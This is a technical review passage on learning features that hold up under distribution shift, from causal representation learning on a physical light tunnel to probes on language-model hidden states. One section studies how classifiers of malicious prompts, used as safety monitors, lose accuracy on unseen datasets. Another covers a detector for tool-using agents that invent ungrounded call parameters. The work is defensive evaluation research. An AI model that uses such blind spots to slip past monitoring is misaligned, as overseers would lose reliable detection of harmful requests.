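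Most of these methods come with a proof of identifiability, but their developers have tested them mainly on synthetic data that satisfy the proof's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a physical device called a light tunnel. It is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera, light sensors and two rotating polarising filters. The experimenters set the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. These five controls are the true factors, so one can check directly whether a method has recovered them.

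The pixel values depend almost linearly on the LED settings, except where the image is overexposed. The filters multiply the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0$, where the small constant $\beta_0$ accounts for the light that leaks through crossed filters. Turning one filter from parallel to 60 degrees cuts the light to roughly a quarter. The factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. A network trained with labels reliably recovered all five controls from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

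Gamella and colleagues also built a synthetic copy of the tunnel, in which a small neural network produces the images and physical formulas produce the sensor readings. The copy has no noise, so the same settings always give the same output. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add noise. The filter angles affect the strength of the camera noise, so the noise is not just a random amount added to a clean image.

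Each of the three methods received the kind of data it was designed for:

- The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, requires a separate dataset for an intervention on each factor. It assumes that each factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and it tries to recover both the factors and the graph of causes between them. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for each of the five factors.
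- The multiview method, by Yao and colleagues, compares different measurements of the same event and tries to recover the factors they share. The measurements were the camera image, a group of current and light readings that depend only on the lamp, and a sensor for each filter angle.
- CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences in which the factors change over time, and it is told which factor someone intervened on at each step.

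The table gives scores for two of the methods, averaged over five training runs. The correlation is between each true factor and its matched feature, and the graph error is the number of causal links one would have to add, remove or reverse to match the true graph. $R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that the features explain.

| Method | Measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Synthetic copy |
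|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Correlation with the true factors | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Graph error | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | $R^2$ for the matching factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest $R^2$ for another factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the copy but failed on the real images, where each run produced a very different graph. Five factors form only ten pairs, so a graph error of 7.6 is large. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the mixing, because that is the main difference between the two datasets. The method has to detect interventions in the features it learns, and they suspect that noise makes this statistical problem too hard.

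Noise cannot explain the other failures, because CITRIS and the multiview method did about as badly on the copy as on the original. The multiview method recovered the three lamp settings from the images and the lamp readings, even though different settings can produce similar readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles, although its assumptions held there and the angle sensors measured the angles almost perfectly. The network for the angle sensors learned its task, but the network for the images did not learn the angles, although the same architecture could do so with labels. The cause of CITRIS's failure remains unclear. Its developers chose between models using a measure that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues omitted that measure for this reason, which may have put CITRIS at a disadvantage.

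To rule out their own mistakes, the researchers tried many settings, reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods. A different architecture or more data might still have helped the multiview method and CITRIS. The researchers also tested only one method per family, chosen partly by whether its code was available. Since they set the controls themselves, the causal links between the factors are artificial, and the experiment tests only assumptions about the mixing. The device is so simple that a method's failure on it suggests it may also fail on harder problems, though success would not show that the method works elsewhere.

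None of this measures accuracy after a distribution shift. A method could fail to separate the filter angles and still provide features that predict some label well under new lighting.

### Independence under interventions

In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) test prediction after a shift but do not try to recover a full causal model. They assume that the relevant factors are labelled and that it is known which ones an intervention changed. In one of their examples, pneumonia ($A$) can cause fluid to collect around the lungs ($B$). A network may then use the fluid to recognise pneumonia and make mistakes when the fluid has another cause. An intervention that sets $B$ at random makes it independent of $A$, so the features for the two should also be independent.

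A linear example shows why adding such data to ordinary training does not solve the problem. Let the network receive $x_A = A + \text{noise}$ and $x_B = B + \text{noise}$, and predict $A$. Without interventions $B = A$, and with them $B$ is independent of $A$. If all variances are 1, the best linear predictors have the following mean squared errors:

| Training | Weight on $x_A$ | Weight on $x_B$ | Error without intervention | Error under intervention |
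|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interventional data | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Half interventional data | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| $x_A$ only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As long as some training data come without interventions, $x_B$ helps predict $A$ on average, so ERM gives it some weight. The predictor that ignores $x_B$ has the same error with and without interventions, but without them it does worse than predictors that use $x_B$.

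Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, learns one set of features for $A$ and another for $B$. On the interventional examples, it penalises dependence between the two, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\, \mathrm{tr}(K_A H K_B H)$$

The matrix $K_A$ contains the similarity of each pair of the $N$ inputs in the features for $A$, $K_B$ does the same for $B$, and $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high if inputs that are similar in one set of features also tend to be similar in the other. Useless features would also be independent, so another term rewards dependence between each set of features and its own label. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that, in the linear case, a penalty of this kind yields the predictor that ignores $x_B$ if the share of interventional data is large enough. In the example above, their condition guarantees this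 at a share of one third, though a smaller share may suffice.

Their main experiment uses points in a plane that form a windmill. $A$ determines the blade and $B$ the distance from the centre. The blades are twisted, so $B$ is much easier to learn, and without interventions the two are always equal. When 1% of the 40,000 training points were interventional, a network trained with ERM predicted $A$ with 99.97% accuracy without interventions but only 58.6% with them. Because $A$ has one value 60% of the time, always guessing that value would have done as well. The next table gives the accuracy under intervention from a larger comparison with five runs per method. "Resampled" means that training used interventional and other data equally often.

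| Method | 50% interventional | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| ERM, resampled | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| IRMv1 | 78.2% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

Only the resampled version of RepLIn beat every baseline at every share of interventional data, although Sreekumar and Boddeti say this of RepLIn in general. At shares of 5% and 1%, the plain version did worse than several baselines, including IRMv1 and group DRO. The resampled version's lead is large, but Sreekumar and Boddeti did not compare it with refitting only the last layer on the interventional points, which would have shown whether RepLIn learns better features. Such refitting has been done on Waterbirds with group-balanced images, which resemble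 interventional data in that the misleading feature does not predict the label.

The other results are more modest. On portraits from CelebA, the researchers selected training images so that smiling and gender were correlated, and compared RepLIn only with resampled ERM. RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy under intervention was 4–7 percentage points smaller. They also tested a graph of five factors, two of which determine the other three by logical rules. When half of the training data were interventional, RepLIn raised the accuracy for one of the two causes from 79.7% to 95.4% under an intervention on one of its effects. With 30% interventional data the gain was less than three points, and with 10% RepLIn was slightly worse than resampled ERM. Few applications have so much interventional data, and some variables can't be randomized, such as whether a hospital patient has fluid on the lungs.

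### Partial invariance

Both IRM and invariant causal prediction look for inputs or features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. If the way the label arises changes in every environment, there may be no such inputs or features. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that prediction can still be possible if some effect of the label is stable and unlabelled inputs from the new environment are available.

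Suppose the risk of a disease at a given age differs between hospitals, but its effect on a blood marker does not. Among patients of age 60, the marker averages 8 in the sick and 2 in the healthy. If $p$ is the share of 60-year-olds who are sick in a new hospital, their average marker value is $8p + 2(1-p)$. An observed average of 5 therefore gives

$$p = \frac{5 - 2}{8 - 2} = 0.5$$

The hospital needs no diagnoses to compute this. In general, Goddard and Xiang write the probability of label $y$ in environment $e$ as

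$$P(Y^e = y \mid X^e_S = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big)$$

where $X_S$ is a selected group of variables, such as age. The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so one can learn it from labelled training data. The function $\psi^e$ changes but does not involve the label, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data. In the example, $\psi^e$ is the average marker value at each age. This is a partial invariance, because only $\rho_y$ has to stay the same.

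If the assumptions hold, the method corrects both the model's predictions and its probabilities for the new hospital. The correction depends on the effect remaining stable. If the new hospital's laboratory measures the marker as 1 too high, the average becomes 6 and the estimate rises to 67%, and unlabelled data would not reveal the error. The method also uses a patient's marker value only to estimate the average, not to make that patient's prediction. With $L$ classes, the method needs $L - 1$ stable effects, although Goddard and Xiang offer a less certain version that needs only one. The method also has to find suitable variables by trying combinations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

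In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, the method was about 95% accurate in the new environment, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilized regression, which looks for relations that stay the same across environments. The simulations satisfied the method's assumptions by design. The method also used unlabelled test data that the baselines did not, so part of the gain may come from having more information. A comparison with domain adaptation methods would be more informative.

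Goddard and Xiang also used the light tunnel, but with measured variables such as light intensity and electric current instead of images, so their method did not have to recover factors. The task was to predict whether the green LED's brightness was low, medium or high. Each of three environments favoured a different level, and each served once as the test environment. The neural-network version of their method was more accurate than all baselines in all three tests. The ordinary network and logistic regression averaged at most 50% accuracy when the test environment favoured low or high brightness, and about 25% when it favoured medium. Guessing among the three levels would give 33%.

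### Choosing the constraint from the data

A user who wants invariant features must decide what should stay the same, and the right choice depends on the causal structure. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) uses the data to choose between three conditions from the methods described earlier.

| Condition | What must be the same in every environment | Method that uses it |
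|---|---|---|
| Conditional alignment | Distribution of the features within each class | C-DANN |
| Invariant prediction | Label probabilities given the features | IRM |
| Marginal alignment | Distribution of the features overall | DANN |

Conditional alignment suits tasks in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The other two suit different structures with hidden common causes. Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, uses HSIC to measure how strongly the current features violate each condition. It turns the violations $V_k$ into weights

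$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta V_j}}$$

and penalises mainly the condition that is already closest to holding. With violations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are almost equal at $\beta = 1$ but 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 at $\beta = 50$. Training starts with a small $\beta$ and increases it, so the method commits to one condition only after the features have become informative. The idea behind this is that useful features can satisfy the right condition, whereas satisfying a wrong one requires discarding information about the label.

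SaCRL also estimates the uncertainty of its choice of constraint, rather than of a single prediction. On synthetic data with a known structure, the choice was right in 95% of runs when the two largest weights differed by more than 0.5, but in only 42% when they differed by less than 0.1. A separate test checks whether any of the conditions holds.

The gains in accuracy are less convincing. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL identified the structure that Behnam and Wang consider correct in 92% of runs and reached a test accuracy of 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. All three are below the 50% expected from guessing on this two-class task. CIRCE, a method that always enforces the condition for that structure, reached only 10.3%, about the accuracy of a classifier that uses only colour. Choosing the right constraint is therefore not enough if the penalty does not change what the network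 learns.

SaCRL beat ERM on three DomainBed datasets, averaging 64.3% on PACS (2.1 points higher), 78.7% on VLCS, which contains photographs from four collections (4.4 points higher), and 59.6% on Office-Home (3.1 points higher). However, Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on the test domain (oracle selection). They also kept the pretrained ResNet-18 frozen. When Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture fully, ERM reached 79.8% on PACS. Behnam and Wang tried full training only with the PACS photographs held out, and there SaCRL (95.0%) did no better than ERM (95.1%). On PACS, their test rejected all three conditions whichever domain they held out, so the method could only select the least bad one.

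### Whether prediction requires full recovery

With labels, the ambiguity between $s$ and $u$ in the lamp example is harmless. A head can compute the brightness as $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt 2$, which does not change with the colour. The features need not be disentangled, as long as the head can combine them correctly. This fits the results on Waterbirds, where networks trained with ERM classified the rare groups well after their last layer was refitted, although nothing in their training separated bird from background. The difficulty is finding the right combination, which requires data in which the factors do not always vary together.

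Full recovery would not guarantee reliable predictions either. If a method extracted shape and colour from Colored MNIST as two perfectly separate features, a head trained with ERM would still rely on colour. Separate features would make it easy to delete colour, but only for someone who already knew it was unreliable.

Recovery matters more when a user has to understand a change or predict its consequences, such as what the camera would show if one filter turned. It could also make uncertainty estimates more specific. If one feature represented the angle of a filter, an unusual value would show that the angle had changed, and the system could withhold only the predictions that depend on it. A distance computed from entangled features shows only that the input is unfamiliar. The light-tunnel results suggest that current methods cannot support this use. When the factors are known and someone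 can label them for at least some of the data, it is simpler to train a network to predict them directly, an approach that worked in the tunnel.

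## Language-model features on unfamiliar text

Training a network to predict labelled factors directly is also the usual way to extract information from a language model. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released openly, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). After each of its 32 layers it has a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. A linear probe computes

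$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. To detect harmful requests, researchers often take the hidden state of the last token in the user's message, which can contain information about the whole message, and let $y = 1$ stand for "harmful". To detect wrong answers, they may average the hidden states over the tokens of the model's answer and take the labels from a comparison with reference answers. This second use is a form of uncertainty estimation. Unlike softmax confidence, the estimate comes from labelled errors, so it has a training distribution of its own and can fail outside it.

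### Testing on an unseen dataset

Researchers usually combine many public datasets and set aside a random share of the examples for testing, so the same datasets appear in training and testing. Suppose one dataset contains only harmless emails and another only harmful one-sentence requests. A probe that only detects whether a text is an email would classify every test example correctly, but it would label all the harmful emails in a third dataset as harmless. Leave-one-dataset-out testing reveals such failures by training a probe on all datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. DomainBed holds out domains in the same way.

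*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on both random splits and held-out datasets, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on held-out datasets, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap was 8.0 points for the larger Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two small Qwen models.

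Results on some datasets were much worse than these figures. When training excluded the dataset being tested, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The probe recognised 90.8% of the harmful requests in one held-out collection and 42.8% in another. In a third, it recognised 98.9%, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model recognised none. A good result on a random split is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do on a particular new source.

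Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last one in the table on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| DANN, treating each dataset as a domain | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
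| Balancing the categories of malicious prompt | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting 22 dataset-dependent features of a sparse autoencoder to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, but the 8.4-point gap is in AUROC, so they are not directly comparable. Still, none of the remedies much changed the Llama probe's accuracy of 81.8% on held-out datasets. DANN's small gain was also unstable across random seeds.

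Fomin attributes the failures to overlap between the directions that identify the dataset and those that indicate a malicious prompt. Suppose malicious and harmless prompts differ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and datasets differ along $(1, 0)$. Deleting the first coordinate removes the difference between datasets but also shrinks the difference between malicious and harmless prompts to 0.8 of its size. In the Llama model, the 16 deleted directions contained 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, while deleting random directions hardly changed it.

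Fomin does not claim that this proves a causal link between the two signals, and the benchmark's composition may explain much of the overlap. Eleven of the 17 held-out test datasets (18 before two were merged) are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier that tells these datasets apart must also separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, so its directions will contain some of the useful signal in any model. The same composition makes DANN a poor choice. Zhao and colleagues' argument about unequal class frequencies implies that if an all-malicious and an all-harmless dataset had the same feature distribution, any classifier's error rates on the two would sum to at least 1. Conditional alignment, which compares only prompts of the same class, would avoid this conflict but was not among the seven remedies.

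The gap in accuracy averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so single-class test sets are not the only problem. However, the probes for those five datasets were trained on many single-class datasets and could have learned the same shortcuts from them.

### Predicting wrong answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes that predict the quality of a model's answers. They trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them under increasingly large shifts. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), is closely related to the risk–coverage curve. They withhold the most uncertain answers first, plot the average quality of the remaining answers as more are withheld, and compute the area $A$ under this curve:

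$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If the area is 0.6 for a random order, 0.9 for a perfect one and 0.75 for the probe, the PRR is 0.5. A negative PRR means the score does worse than a random order.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes are small neural networks that take the average hidden state of the answer as input. The short answers come from three question-answering datasets, and the long texts come from one medical question-answering dataset and two sets of news summaries.

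| Data used to train the probe | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long texts, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

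The probability the model assigns to its own answer can be used instead of the probe and needs no training. On the short answers, this probability had a PRR of 0.57, and the probe did better only when trained on data from the test dataset. With Gemma-2-9B, the probability was better even then (0.64 against 0.58). On long texts, the probability was no better than a random order, and the probe was useful only on the dataset it was trained on.

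Some choices had a much larger effect under shift than on familiar data. Using only the last token of the answer, instead of the average over its tokens, lowered the PRR from 0.58 to 0.57 on familiar data and from 0.25 to 0.09 for probes trained on a different task. These figures are averages over the two models on a smaller set of tests. Middle layers were also more robust than the last one, as Odonnat and colleagues also found for image transformers.

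The measured degradation also depends on how the answers are graded. The figures above use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with a reference. When a language model graded the short answers instead, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.68 on its own dataset to 0.45 under the largest shift, a smaller decline than with AlignScore. On medical answers, probes trained on a language model's grades had a PRR of −0.08 when evaluated with AlignScore, even without a change of dataset, so the two grading methods evidently measure different qualities.

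Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately. They conclude that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but that how they encode it changes between datasets. For example, right and wrong answers might differ along one direction in the first dataset and along a perpendicular direction in the second. A probe fitted to the first would then give every answer in the second the same score, although a new probe could separate right from wrong perfectly. Refitting a head on frozen Waterbirds features also relied on information that was present but unused, and it also needed suitable labels.

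However, a new probe that does well within a dataset may depend on a spurious feature rather than a general signal of correctness in the model. For example, if a model answers most chemistry questions correctly and most sports questions incorrectly, a probe can predict its errors from the topic alone. The relation between topic and correctness would change in a dataset about history.

Stacey and colleagues also tried a combined score that relies on the probe near its training data and increasingly on the answer's probability farther away, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. For Llama's short answers, its PRR was 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 on a held-out dataset and 0.57 in the three harder tests. The last figure equals the PRR of the answer's probability alone, so under large shifts the method helped mainly by dropping the probe. The method does not solve the problem for long texts, where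 the answer's probability is uninformative. It also ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, so it cannot score answers one at a time without modification.

### The Latent Critic

If the relation between hidden states and errors is unstable, one can change the hidden states. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. An agent might book a flight by calling a function with an origin, a destination and a date. If the user mentioned only the destination and the agent makes up a date, the date is ungrounded, even if it is a sensible guess.

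Their detector, the Latent Critic, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

The unmodified model writes the tool call while the adapted version processes the same text. After the call, a special trigger token prompts the adapted version to classify the call as acceptable, using the wrong tool, or containing an ungrounded parameter, and to name any such parameter. Only errors in this verdict count towards the training loss.

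The following AUROC values are for detecting ungrounded parameters with Qwen3-4B. The judge is a separate model of similar size that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh fine-tuned to give the same verdicts from the text alone.

| Detector | Familiar kind of scenario | Shifted scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original hidden states | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Two-layer probe on the original hidden states | 0.808 | 0.678 |
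| Linear probe on the adapted hidden states | 0.944 | 0.915 |
| Latent Critic's own verdict | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Fine-tuned text judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Checking whether the value occurs in the conversation | 0.670 | 0.731 |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh interpret the jump from 0.616 to 0.915 as evidence that the adapter amplifies an uncertainty signal that the original model already had, and makes it stable under shift. However, the adapter was trained on 16,000 examples with the labels that the probe has to predict. A probe on its hidden states is therefore close to a new last layer for a fine-tuned classifier, and should do almost as well as that classifier.

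The adapted model can also reread the conversation and check whether the user gave a date, without using any uncertainty in the original model. The text judge can do only this, and its score of 0.884 under shift accounts for most of the improvement over the original probe. The crude check for matching words also did better than that probe under shift. The judge is based on a newer Qwen model, so the remaining difference of 0.041 does not isolate the value of access to the hidden states. A probe on the judge's hidden states would be a useful comparison. If it transferred equally well, fine-tuning on the task would be enough to explain the transfer.

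The researchers also copied the trigger token's hidden state from an ungrounded call into the processing of a grounded one. Doing this in a late layer changed the Critic's verdict to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases. They take this as causal evidence that the Critic relies on internal signals instead of the text. But the model computes its verdict from the trigger token's hidden state, so by the late layers that state would contain the verdict however the model had reached it.

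The shift was also fairly narrow. The test used 200 scenarios from ToolAlpaca, a dataset that describes real software services in 50 categories. Its tools and tasks were new, but the tools in the familiar test had also been absent from training. In both tests, the same language model played a user who revealed information gradually, and the definition of an ungrounded parameter stayed the same. Real users might phrase their requests quite differently. The share of ungrounded calls fell from 35.0% in the familiar test to 20.7% in the ToolAlpaca test, which partly explains why the Critic's F1 score fell from 0.870 to 0.670. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other calls, the Critic caught about 39% of ungrounded calls in both tests.

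The results are less encouraging for a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Under shift, the Critic's AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.649 and the judge's fell from 0.903 to 0.630, while the original probe's was 0.514. Adaptation improved detection but did not make the detector reliable on the new scenarios. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh acknowledge that the signal weakens when the original model starts to produce poor calls.

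The advantage of using the Critic to withhold doubtful actions is that it identifies the problem. In simulated conversations under shift, the Qwen agent filled in 52.5% of its parameters correctly without intervention and 66.8% when the system blocked flagged calls and named the invented parameter. The share of required parameters it supplied barely changed, from 26.6% to 25.3%, but fell to 21.3% when the message did not name the parameter. The agent completed hardly any of the shifted tasks in full with any version, because it also made many other mistakes.

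### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also produces new features from hidden states, but it learns without labels and does not change the language model. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer vector $c$, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct $h$:

$$c = \max(0, \; W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = Dc, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

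The last term is the sparsity constraint. Suppose the columns of $D$ include the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the hidden state is $(1, 1)$. Reconstructing it from the first two directions takes two active features with a total strength of 2. The third direction can reconstruct it on its own with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The columns of $D$ must have a fixed length, since the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking $c$ and enlarging $D$.

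The assumption behind this constraint is that a hidden state combines a few concepts from a large vocabulary, each with its own direction. The autoencoder that Fomin used for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active for a typical token. If each feature corresponded to one concept, a probe could use the relevant concepts and ignore those that only identify the dataset.

Results from 2025 cast doubt on this hope. Fomin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 tasks, and that probes on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than probes on the original hidden states in 98% of settings. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for practical uses of sparse autoencoders and said it would give research on them lower priority.

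Fomin's own results are mixed. On held-out datasets, the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.838 with Llama, compared with 0.912 for the original hidden states. With Gemma, the sparse features were more accurate than the hidden states (76.2% versus 68.3%). The sparse features also retained dataset signals, and a classifier could identify the source dataset from them with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% from the original hidden states of the same Llama layer.

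To find features that depend on one dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a weight of 2 falls to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 0.06/2 = 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.5 for $r_j$, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe depended on a single dataset. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features could replace them. Labelling features as shortcuts may help explain a decision, but deleting them did not make the probe generalize.

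Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders differently, to measure how unfamiliar a text is to a language model. They reasoned that unfamiliar text should be hard to reconstruct, require unusual features, or both. They add the two effects in what they call an energy score, unrelated to the logit-based score of the same name:

$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{s} + \sum_i c_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

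Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on one example in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength to the score, while a feature active on one in ten adds 2.2 times.

The researchers tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model they had trained only on simple children's stories without typing errors. The number of active features rose as they added typing errors to more words, by up to nearly 30% when every word contained one. The mean score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had errors. They then sorted misspelt stories by score and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different tenths. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile ended with a loss over 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. Selecting stories by this score also worked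 better than selecting by entropy or Mahalanobis distance.

The benefit is small and depends on the layer. These results come from the sixth of eight layers, but in the middle layers, the stories with medium scores were the most useful. The experiment also has an unusually clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, which would not exist for a model trained on much of the internet.

Suresh and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on exam questions with typing errors in 5% of the words. The errors lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and made more autoencoder features active. Because adding errors caused both changes, the averages do not establish that the features could identify which answers were wrong, as selective prediction would require.

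In another experiment, the researchers used the autoencoder to change the model. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 passages from Spoken-SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with error-prone automatic transcripts of speech. The adapters moved the autoencoder features of the transcripts towards the average features of the corresponding clean passages. Exact-match accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between them shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain seems to be a general improvement at the task. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether the sparse features contributed to the gain.

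This work is compatible with the negative results from 2025. A probe on sparse features needs individual features to correspond to useful concepts, and it loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The energy score does not need interpretable features, and it uses the reconstruction error as evidence of unfamiliarity. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be more useful for measuring shift than as classifier inputs, although the evidence that they can measure shift comes mostly from text with artificial typing errors.

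### Invariant gradient alignment

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies the idea of invariance across environments to training a reasoning model. A larger model, GPT-4.5, extracts the logical structure of a problem and rewrites it as four problems, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. For example, a calculation with prices could become a calculation of drug doses. A smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, then learns from worked solutions to all four versions.

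If the smaller model learns the shared logic, all four versions should change a given weight in a similar way. Let $g_{n,d}$ be the gradient of the loss on version $n$ with respect to weight $d$, and let $\bar g_d$ be the mean over the $N$ versions. The method reduces the update wherever the gradients disagree:

$$V_d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (g_{n,d} - \bar g_d)^2, \qquad \text{update} \propto e^{-\tau V_d}\, \bar g_d$$

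With $\tau = 0.5$, a weight with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 receives the full update of 1. A weight with gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 has the same mean but a variance of 4, so its update is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. IRM penalises a representation that needs different heads in different environments, while this method limits each weight's update directly. The method must then compress the masked update to fit the LoRA adapter.

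On ARB, a benchmark of graduate-level problems, accuracy under shift was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| Best of the eight baselines | 73.2% |
| Four versions of each problem, gradients averaged without the mask | 75.1% |
| Four versions with the mask | 79.4% |

The rewritten problems account for 10.0 of the 14.3 points gained over ordinary fine-tuning. Even without the mask, they led to higher accuracy than every baseline, which suggests that the baselines did not train on the same data. The shift is also less severe than withholding ARB's law and biology problems from training would suggest, because two of the four versions of each training problem are about law and science, and the science versions include biology.

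It is unclear how the mask could have produced the other 4.3 points. Each adapted weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so if its gradient has length 1, the average squared entry is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Variances of that size make $e^{-\tau V_d}$ practically 1 for every weight. The mask would therefore do nothing unless the gradients were rescaled first, and the published algorithm doesn't include that step. Several variations of the method also each lowered accuracy by exactly the same amount on three benchmarks, such as 3.2 points on all three, even though results varied by about half a point between random seeds. The claim for the mask needs an independent replication.

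Cheng and colleagues also report that the total variance of hidden states across versions of the same problem fell from 0.142 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.031. Like the graph penalty, this variance depends on the scale of the features, so a lower value does not necessarily mean that the model is more consistent.

The data-splitting experiment is more convincing because it needs no assumption about the mask. When versions of the same problem could appear in both training and test data, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, apparently because the model could recognise a problem's structure from a version in another subject. A reliable test therefore has to keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split, just as a test of a prompt classifier has to keep each dataset together.
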